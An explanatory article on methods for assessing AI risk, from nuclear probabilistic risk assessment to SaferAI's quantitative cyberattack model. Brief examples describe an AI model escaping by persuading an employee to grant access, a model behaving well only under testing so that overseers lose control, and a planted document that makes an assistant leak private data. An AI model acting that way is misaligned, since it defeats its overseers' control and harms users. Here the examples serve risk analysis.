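# Risk assessment methods for AI and the problem of extrapolating rapid growth in capability and investment

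## What risk assessment is and why AI is said to strain it

Risk assessment is the practice of working out what could go wrong with an activity or technology, how likely that is, and how bad the result would be. Nuclear engineers, insurers and aircraft makers have done it for decades, but developers of advanced AI are newer to it. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety all call for developers to assess large-scale risks but leave the method largely open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Assessing AI is difficult partly because a stronger model replaces the last one within months, while a reactor design can stay in service for forty years.

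### Hazard, likelihood and severity

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave a definition of risk that engineering textbooks still include. It describes a risk analysis as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answers form a list in which each row contains a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its severity, or damage, *x*. The risk is the whole list, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

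A hazard is a source of possible harm, while risk also includes how likely that harm is. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than on the liner Queen Elizabeth. Kaplan and Garrick express this as a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, and add that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. An AI model's skill at finding flaws in software is likewise a hazard, and how much risk it creates depends on who uses it and what safeguards are in place.

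Engineers often compress the list into a single number. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives the usual formula, probability multiplied by consequence, so a risk may be expressed in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but a government would prepare for them differently. They preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence, and to draw a curve showing the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage.

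They also held that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside, but anyone who had heard about the snake would have disagreed. Every risk assessment is likewise a judgement based on the information available at the time.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000, which divides risk assessment into identifying, analysing and evaluating a risk. For example, if a language model writes persuasive email, identifying its risks includes noticing that criminals could use it for phishing, messages that trick employees into giving up their passwords. Analysing that risk means estimating how many more break-ins would follow and what they would cost. Evaluating it means comparing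 the estimate with criteria fixed beforehand and deciding whether the developer can accept the risk or must reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that nobody can make this decision by looking at the risk alone, because people accept a risk for the benefits that come with it and should refuse even a small one if they could get the same benefits more safely.

### Why AI is thought to be different

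The nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how their machines fail. Their analysts draw fault trees and event trees, diagrams that break an accident down into component failures and attach a probability to each. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts cannot specify failures in advance for the most capable AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended surroundings. A language model may help with a diagnosis, a stock forecast and a piece of code, and it can fail differently in each. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, call such models multi-hazard systems. Safety standards start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

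*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects the idea that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, because automated planning, learning from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories. It says the new features are how widely people can reuse one trained model and how easily they can connect it to tools. But a deployed system's autonomy, memory and access to resources depend on what its operators build around the model, so assessors cannot infer them from the model's breadth.

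An open-ended list of failures would matter less if there were a long record of how often things go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick answered the objection that such a list omits scenarios nobody has thought of by adding a category labelled "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That fact is stronger evidence when the record is long. Suppose an unforeseen failure happens once in ten years on average. A plant would then have only a 2% chance of running for forty years without one, so forty years without such a failure would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. An AI model would have a 90% chance of running for one year without a failure, so a year without one is very weak evidence, and the developer may have replaced the model by the second year. Zanotti and colleagues class many AI systems as experimental technologies because there is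 too little experience of running them to judge their risks in advance.

Adversaries make the record even less useful, because they look for weak points and change their methods when defences improve. Established ways of quantifying cyber risk do allow for attackers, but Jackson and colleagues argue that these methods were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and cannot follow rapid changes in what attackers are able to do.

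These difficulties would remain even if AI stopped improving. Other arguments concern speed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) stresses that software is easy to copy and repurpose. The number of people exposed to a new model can therefore climb within days. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had a million users five days later. A fleet of nuclear reactors, by contrast, takes decades to grow, and its operators learn from the early units before they build the later ones.

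Unlike a bridge or a vaccine, AI may also help to build its successors. If AI systems do part of that research, progress could accelerate itself, an effect that the developer Anthropic now tries to measure. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps speakers' chains of reasoning about AI risk. Ten speakers feared systems that improve or replicate themselves until they escape human control. Nine argued more simply that capabilities advance while safety work, governance and public understanding lag behind.

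The last and most direct argument about speed is that measures of AI capability have been doubling in months. Simple arithmetic shows how this affects a risk assessment.

### Growth curves and the ageing assessment

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double. If the doubling time is T, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) after time t. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, but its percentage growth falls as it approaches a ceiling, and it eventually levels off.

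All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every four months. The superexponential also takes four months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The logistic curve at first grows almost as fast as the exponential, then levels off toward a ceiling of 100.

| Months elapsed | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
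| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 415 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 3.8 million | 84 |

No realistic measurement could tell the curves apart after six months, but they differ greatly after three years. The superexponential in the table would reach infinity in month 40, because its ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time, so no real quantity could follow it for long. The logistic forecast also has a weakness, because the forecaster has to choose the ceiling and the early data hardly constrain it.

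Analysts usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples rather than equal amounts. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64, so a quantity that doubles every four months rises by the same distance every four months and forms a straight line. The equation of this line is log₂ N(t) = log₂ N(0) + t/T, where T is the doubling time and the slope is 1/T. Superexponential growth bends above the line, and logistic growth bends below it. The scale makes a trend easy to see, but it also makes a large error look small. A doubling time of six months rather than four gives a slightly flatter line, yet after two years it means 16-fold growth instead of 64-fold.

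Suppose an evaluator measures the best available AI model in January, and the best score in the field doubles every four months. After six months, or one and a half doublings, the best model scores about 2.8 times the January figure. The factor is 8 after twelve months and 64 after twenty-four. The January report may still describe the January model correctly, but a company or regulator that renews its assessment once a year, and uses it in the meantime to judge current models, ends the year with a figure that is one-eighth of the current one. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page from a project that adapts nuclear-style risk assessment to AI, lists among its own method's weaknesses that AI may advance faster than assessors can work.

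This arithmetic does not measure harm. The quantity that doubles might be an AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A time horizon is neither a probability nor an amount of damage, so it does not belong in any column of Kaplan and Garrick's list. A criminal whose software writes phishing messages eight times as fast does not steal eight times as many passwords if mail filters catch nearly all the messages. Some of the relevant numbers cannot grow 64-fold, because an event with a 2% chance of happening this year would then have a probability of 128%. Harm can also grow faster than capability. If a criminal group lacks only one of the skills it needs for a crime, a modest improvement in that skill may make the whole crime possible. To estimate risk from a capability figure, an assessor needs a risk model, a structured account of the steps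 from hazard to harm.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their position on the gap between AI's capability and the harm it causes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish four stages, which are the invention of new AI methods, the building of products, the decision to use those products (adoption), and the slower social process in which firms, habits and laws adjust (diffusion). They argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage, and that both benefits and harms arrive mainly at the end of the process.

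Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from it for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. Their modern examples contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess from a few hours of play against itself, with self-driving cars, whose developers went through a similar loop of trial and improvement for more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That last figure is more than two years old and is now weaker evidence than the general mechanism.

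In the safety half of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They put the main defences downstream, in mail filters, browser protections, staff training and, against biological weapons, controls on buying dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. On this view, an assessor should track the balance between offence and defence in each field, not just the growth in offensive capability.

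They also deny that self-improving AI would change the conclusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which followed in September 2025, they judged the field to be nowhere near self-improving AI, but their argument does not depend on this. Many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside it, in regulation, access and the pace of real-world experiments, and a system cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

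Kaplan and Garrick see probability as the tool for cases where data are lacking. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing that a usable probability needs either a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and they note that forecasters' estimates of it often differ by orders of magnitude. Both positions are coherent, because a probability can honestly express what someone knows and still be too imprecise to base a law on.

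Critics have attacked the analogy with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this shows AI to be continuous with the past. Electric motors could not redesign the factory, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that sufficiently advanced AI systems could speed up their own adoption by adapting to each organisation, learning on the job and removing obstacles to their use. If so, the forty-year delay is the wrong precedent. However, approval procedures, liability and organised opposition could still slow adoption, and it is not obvious that more capable AI would overcome them.

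A more damaging objection concerns misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the argument about slow economic change but rejected the conclusion about danger. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. This removes the main constraint on one class of risk. That risk then depends on the contest between attackers and defenders, where the doubling time matters again. Kapoor and Narayanan put freely downloadable models at most a few months behind the best ones. If the lag is four months and capability doubles every four months, defenders have one doubling in which to prepare.

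Their remedy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They point out that programs were better than people at finding software flaws long before language models arrived, and that defenders came to rely on those programs. They also acknowledge that earlier transitions were rough, that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that governments have been slow to fund better defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, and the balance between offence and defence as uncertain. Safeguards can in principle keep pace with a growing hazard, but whether they are doing so has to be measured.

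### What each side would expect to observe

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will stay slow even while capability advances rapidly, so test scores should climb steeply while hours of use, productivity and the organisation of work change gradually. A single new model, whether disappointing or brilliant, neither supports nor refutes their view, as they said when interest in their essay rose after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They have also made two narrower, testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

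If AI breaks the old pattern, the delay between a new ability and its effects should shrink with each generation of models. Firms would put AI to serious use without years of reorganisation first, criminals would exploit new abilities within months, and research would speed up as AI took over more of it.

The measures have to match the claim being tested. Narayanan's slides on the essay pair the stages with different measures, starting with benchmarks for methods, then studies of uplift (how much better people perform with AI than without it), surveys of users and finally economic statistics. So far the later measures have not settled the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, which favours the fast view, but that economy-wide effects were still absent. Their absence could mean that integration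 is slow, or it could reflect the start of a productivity J-curve, in which output stagnates while firms reorganise, then rises.

There is less evidence on misuse. The most useful data would track how long criminals take to exploit a new capability and how much damage they then do in each sector. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 that little was known about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public record, draws on news reports, so its counts depend on which incidents journalists choose to cover.

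## Probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear power to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of an accident that has never happened. Analysts break the accident into smaller failures that have happened before, such as a pump not starting, find out how often each one occurs, and calculate how likely they are to combine. Nuclear regulators took up the method in the 1970s, and some researchers now want AI developers to use a version of it.

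### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, counts its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Sixty people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the time, American power companies ran about fifty reactors of the types studied. Only a meltdown of a reactor's fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity, and these reactors had not had one in some 200 reactor-years. That record was too short to show whether a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

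Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a trigger, such as a burst pipe, and runs forwards, branching at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and runs backwards to everything that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that would each be enough. Analysts use fault trees to calculate the probabilities of the event tree's branches.

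A hypothetical reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and a single electricity supply for both. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the supply fails one time in 10,000. In the fault tree, cooling fails if both pumps fail (1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000) or if the supply fails (one in 10,000), for a total of about 2 in 10,000. In the event tree, a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, cooling then fails 2 times in 10,000, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten. Multiplying along the branches gives a yearly chance of 2 in 10 million for a meltdown and 2 in 100 million for a large release.

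This calculation treats the two pumps as independent. Suppose instead that in one pump failure out of ten, whatever stops one pump also stops the other, perhaps because the same technician serviced both badly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both pumps then fail together one time in 1,000, and the chance of a meltdown is five and a half times higher, although neither pump has become less reliable.

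For the real reactors, Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With a hundred reactors running, it estimated a one in a million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people within a short time, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The team said its probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the yearly chance of a meltdown at each reactor might be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

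Critics attacked these figures, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the factor of five was too small. There was little data on many components. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. The reviewers also doubted how the team had handled common causes of failure, and their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core.

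Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one rod failure in every hundred involves all the rods, all three fail one time in a million (10⁻⁶). The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as high, and the team had no good reason to prefer one average to the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". Operating experience also suggested that the study was too optimistic about shutdown failures. In 659 reactor-years, a test had found one shutdown system out of order, which implied a failure rate four to five times the study's estimate.

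EPRI, the power companies' research institute, disagreed about the overall direction of the error. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) saying that the commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But Lewis's group had called the underlying method sound, and the NRC supported its wider use. Staff could use it to compare designs, rank accident sequences and, where they had adequate data, calculate absolute failure probabilities.

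Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In a short history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, credits the accident with rescuing PRA. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as large contributors to the risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. The study's ranking of the dangers had proved useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

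### Ten techniques from other industries

AI developers could borrow other risk assessment techniques besides PRA. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) found more than a hundred techniques in an international standard and in the practice of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten that seemed suited to catastrophic risks from AI.

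| Stage | Technique | What assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for the risks in each |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Work back from a harm to its causes by repeatedly asking why |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another, including feedback loops |
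| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect experts' forecasts anonymously over several rounds |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the chance of the others |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Map the controls before and after an unwanted event |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for ways in which a whole system of controls could fail |
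| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer set questions before a routine decision |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Place risks on a grid of likelihood and severity |

They left out plain fault trees and event trees because diagrams of yes-or-no events in straight causal chains seemed too simple for risks that also depend on politics and competition between companies. Bow tie analysis uses parts of both. Assessors write the unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then add the controls that should block each path.

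Koessler and Schuett suggest using a bow-tie diagram to analyze how an AI model might copy itself out of a developer's computers. One cause would be the model persuading an employee to give it access, and requiring two people to approve any access would help prevent this. One consequence would be that staff don't know whether they have found every copy, and automatic searches for copies would limit the damage. A developer could see at a glance which paths have no controls. But the diagram leaves out interactions between causes, and an attacker who obtained it could use it to find weak points.

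STPA deals with accidents in which no part has broken. Assessors draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. They then ask how a controller could create a hazard by omitting a command, giving it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or ending it too soon or too late. For example, an aircraft's crew may not brake by hand after the automatic brake has failed.

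In an AI company, the controllers include the engineers who supervise a training run, the command might be to shut the run down, and the feedback comes from tests of the model. If the model behaves well only during tests, the engineers see good results and do not give the command. The staff have then lost control, even though the shutdown switch works and they follow their instructions. A fault tree that covers only broken components could easily miss this. But STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett advise starting with bow ties and keeping STPA for complicated cases.

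Risk matrices help developers decide what to do about the risks they have assessed. Assessors rate each risk for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and the cell where the ratings meet determines its priority. A developer could set a rule against selling a model while any risk is in the top category. It could also compare catastrophic risks with ordinary business ones, perhaps by adding a "global" level of severity and giving severity more weight than likelihood. Where nobody can estimate likelihood, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, meaning how well existing controls would handle the risk.

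The grid is easy to misread. Its levels are ranks, so two risks at level 1 do not add up to one at level 2. The result also depends on how finely the assessors divide the risks. If they split "criminals use the model for fraud" into ten kinds of fraud, each kind is less likely than the whole and may fall into a lower category, although the total danger is the same.

Koessler and Schuett do not think the ten techniques are enough, and say developers also need methods made for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

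### PRA for AI, step by step

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment tried to build such a method while keeping numerical estimates. They have put their "PRA for AI" framework into a spreadsheet for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors begin by recording the system's design, uses and safeguards, and the period their estimates will cover.

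They then search for hazards one aspect of the system at a time. The aspects fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, which are the system's tools and connections, such as internet access
- impact domains, the people, institutions or parts of nature that could suffer

Assessors imagine each aspect in turn reaching its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at its intended task. The two can combine. For example, a system that plans well but misjudges side effects can efficiently carry out an unsafe plan. In more thorough versions, assessors also examine pairs of aspects.

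Assessors next trace a pathway from each hazard to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that adds outside documents to its store of reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among them. When an employee later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards private data to the attacker. Assessors can build such a pathway forwards from the system, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They also consider how the harm might spread. If many hospitals rely on the same model, for example, they may all make the same mistake about the same group of patients.

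Assessors then give each scenario a severity level from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic), using reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A likelihood level from 0 to 8 stands for a range of odds. Level 8 covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and level 0 covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. To choose a level, they estimate each step of the pathway and combine the results. In the simplest case there are three steps:

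P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

In an invented example, a developer wants to estimate the chance that someone will use its new model to shut down a city's water supply within a year. Its assessors put the chance that the model can find the necessary software flaws at 25%. If it can, they estimate a 10% chance that someone tries, and if someone tries, an 8% chance that the water stops. The estimated probability of a shutdown is therefore 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.002, or one in 500.

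Each of those inputs is a judgement. If all three were three times too low, the true figure would be about one in 19, and if all three were three times too high, about one in 13,500. Errors will often partly cancel, so these extremes are unlikely, but the example shows why Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities.

When a team does the assessment, its members first make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The spreadsheet uses the highest estimate that remains. A risk matrix converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest level for each group of aspects and overall, and a breakdown by six kinds of damage to society, such as failure of critical infrastructure. It comes with a count of scenarios in each cell of the severity and likelihood grid and a log of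 the reasoning behind every estimate. The log addresses one of the complaints about Rasmussen's study, that outsiders could hardly follow its calculations.

### Which assumptions survive

Classical PRA starts from a list of the important failures. Rasmussen's team could not prove that its list was complete, but had a good argument that it had missed little, because a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel and physics limits the ways in which fuel can melt. Harm from AI does not have to pass through a common stage like this, since it can come through a power grid, a bank or a laboratory. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore take a structured sample of hazards instead of trying to list them all. A sample can reveal dangers that an unguided discussion would miss, but it cannot support a claim that the dangers it leaves out are small.

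They also drop the assumption that the system consists of parts with stable failure rates. A pump that failed one time in 100 last year will probably fail at about the same rate this year. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts of this kind, and further training can change how the whole network behaves. Assessors use tests of the current model and their own judgement instead of component statistics.

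The practice of splitting a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities remains. It is correct only if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In the water example, a model skilled enough to find the flaws may also make an attack more likely to succeed, and an assessor who estimated the three steps in isolation would then underestimate the risk. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with its control rods.

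Lewis's group accepted expert judgement for single steps when the experts knew that kind of event well. It compared such judgement to racecourse odds, which match the results closely over many races. It advised extra caution where there was no experience at all, as is the case for many steps in an AI pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their results as absolute risk estimates, but by the standard the NRC adopted in 1979, most of them would be safer to use as a ranking. It is also unclear how closely two teams' estimates would agree. When the paper appeared, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and reviewers had asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start.

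Broad probability bands are precise enough to rank scenarios. If two scenarios are equally severe and their estimated probabilities are three tenfold bands apart, a developer can work on the likelier one first, because the order holds even if one estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the loss of precision but prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

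Bands are much less useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Suppose a regulator tolerates a chance of one in 500, and the assessors have placed the system in a band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The risk may be anywhere from half the limit to five times the limit. A new safeguard that halves the risk will usually leave the system in the same band, so the developer gets no credit for it. The highest level on the report card can also mislead, because it is the maximum across scenarios rather than their sum. Ten independent scenarios with a chance of one in 500 each have a combined chance of about one in 50, but they produce the same top level as one such scenario.

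### When to repeat the assessment

The nuclear industry could work with slow risk assessments. The NRC published a draft successor to Rasmussen's study in April 1989, more than thirteen years after the original. An AI developer that spent three years on an assessment, as Rasmussen's team did, would finish long after it had replaced the model it was assessing.

Koessler and Schuett recommend assessing risks before training, before fine-tuning and before release, and also at regular intervals and whenever circumstances change. They suggest reviewing even general lists of risk types every three or six months. It is better to update a finished PRA for AI assessment when the system changes than on a fixed schedule, because the estimates apply to one version of the system with particular tools and safeguards.

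In the water example, two changes that could both happen within a month would move the scenario up a band. If tests confirm that the model can find the flaws, the first factor rises from 25% to 100%. The chance of harm quadruples from one in 500 to one in 125, which is still inside the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the developer then releases the model more widely and the chance of misuse doubles, the chance of harm rises to about one in 62, which is above that band.

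A fixed review schedule is still useful for catching gradual change. If the likelihood of a harm doubled every four months, it would cross a tenfold band in about thirteen months, and an estimate that began in the middle of the band would leave it in less than seven. At that rate, a yearly review would often come too late.

Because the log links each estimate to a pathway and its assumptions, assessors can rework only the pathways that a new tool or a removed safeguard affects. The log saves much less work when there is a new model, because they have to reconsider every judgement about capability. Rasmussen's team warned readers against multiplying its figure by 1,000 to predict the danger from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because the later reactors would differ from the ones it had studied. It expected them to be safer. AI assessors have the same reason not to apply an old figure to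 a new model, but a more capable model may well be more dangerous.

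## A numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Experts usually have to repeat their risk assessment when a new AI model appears. The French non-profit SaferAI has tried to avoid this by asking experts about several levels of AI ability, including levels that no model has reached. An assessor can then test a new model and use its score to look up an updated estimate of the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks, with results in dollars of damage per year.

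### From scenario to annual damage

The method has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI ability, estimate how AI changes each factor, and combine the results.

To choose scenarios, Murray and colleagues classified attacks by attacker, target and type, which gave 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into well-guarded defence sites, and favoured those in which AI seemed likely to help. The final cyber study had nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

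Each scenario has four factors:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Counting attackers and attempts separately lets an assessor distinguish AI that makes each attack more effective from AI that makes attacks more common. An attack usually has several stages, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage. As in an event tree, each of these is the probability of completing a stage given that the attacker completed the one before.

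The team estimated the risk without AI from police reports, industry surveys and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. One scenario covers attacks on small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team estimated that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% succeed and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year.

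Murray and colleagues checked this figure against the criminals' income. Ransoms account for about a fifth of the damage, so the ten groups together would collect roughly $21 million a year. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the tracking firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team also falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

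The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for factors that nobody can observe directly. SaferAI used scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. A developer can run a benchmark cheaply on every new model. An experiment that compares people working with and without AI gives better evidence of uplift, but it is expensive and covers only the model that the participants used.

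In a hypothetical example, an assessor wants to know how a new AI model will affect a type of fraud against small firms. The model's benchmark score corresponds to the values in the "with AI" column.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI (best guess) | Increase | Lowest and highest values with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times | 40 to 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 | 1.5 times | 30 to 120 |
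| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times | 4% to 20% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.1 times | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Annual damage | $10 million | $31.7 million | 3.2 times | |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but annual damage more than triples because the increases multiply. An assessor who looked at each factor alone could easily think the model made little difference.

### Getting numbers from experts

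No data set links a benchmark score to the number of criminal groups, so the values in the "with AI" column have to come from expert judgement. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi technique. Experts first make their own estimates, then discuss them as a group and revise them privately, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.

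The organisers typically name a benchmark task and ask each expert to suppose that it is the hardest one an AI can solve, meaning that the AI succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to complete a given stage of the attack. Experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The organisers then fill in the values between these estimates, so that any score on the benchmark corresponds to a value of the factor.

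For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. An expert might say 60 groups, at least 40 and at most 120, with 80% confidence. The best guess and the two ends of the range make up a three-point estimate. Experts choose their own level of confidence because people asked for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%, tend to misjudge how wide it should be.

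Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors, so five levels of ability require up to 50 estimates per expert in each round. SaferAI skipped any stage that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, since AI could add little there, but one scenario still took up to a month of part-time work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed only the small-business ransomware scenario.

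The experts' answers were uneven. Murray and colleagues reasoned that an expert whose estimate was far from the group's average should also give a wide range, and measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. One expert's value for a factor with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of ability.

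### Combining the ranges

Multiplying best guesses produces a single figure and discards the experts' uncertainty. Multiplying all the lowest values in the example gives $3.8 million, and multiplying all the highest gives $576 million. That range is too wide to be useful, and its ends are very unlikely, as in the water-supply example.

Monte Carlo simulation gives a better answer. A computer draws a random number of criminal groups from the range of 40 to 120, with values near the best guess more likely than the extremes. It draws the other three factors in the same way, multiplies the four numbers and records the result. After thousands of repetitions (SaferAI ran 100,000), the results show how likely each level of damage is. In the example, about 90% of the results fall between $20 million and $95 million. The average is about $49 million, higher than the $31.7 million from the best guesses,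 because every range extends further above its best guess than below it.

SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random for each repetition and uses that expert's estimates for all the factors. Disagreement between the experts therefore widens the final range. An assessor could report from the output, for example, that annual damage has a 5% chance of exceeding $95 million, and a regulator could compare that with a limit.

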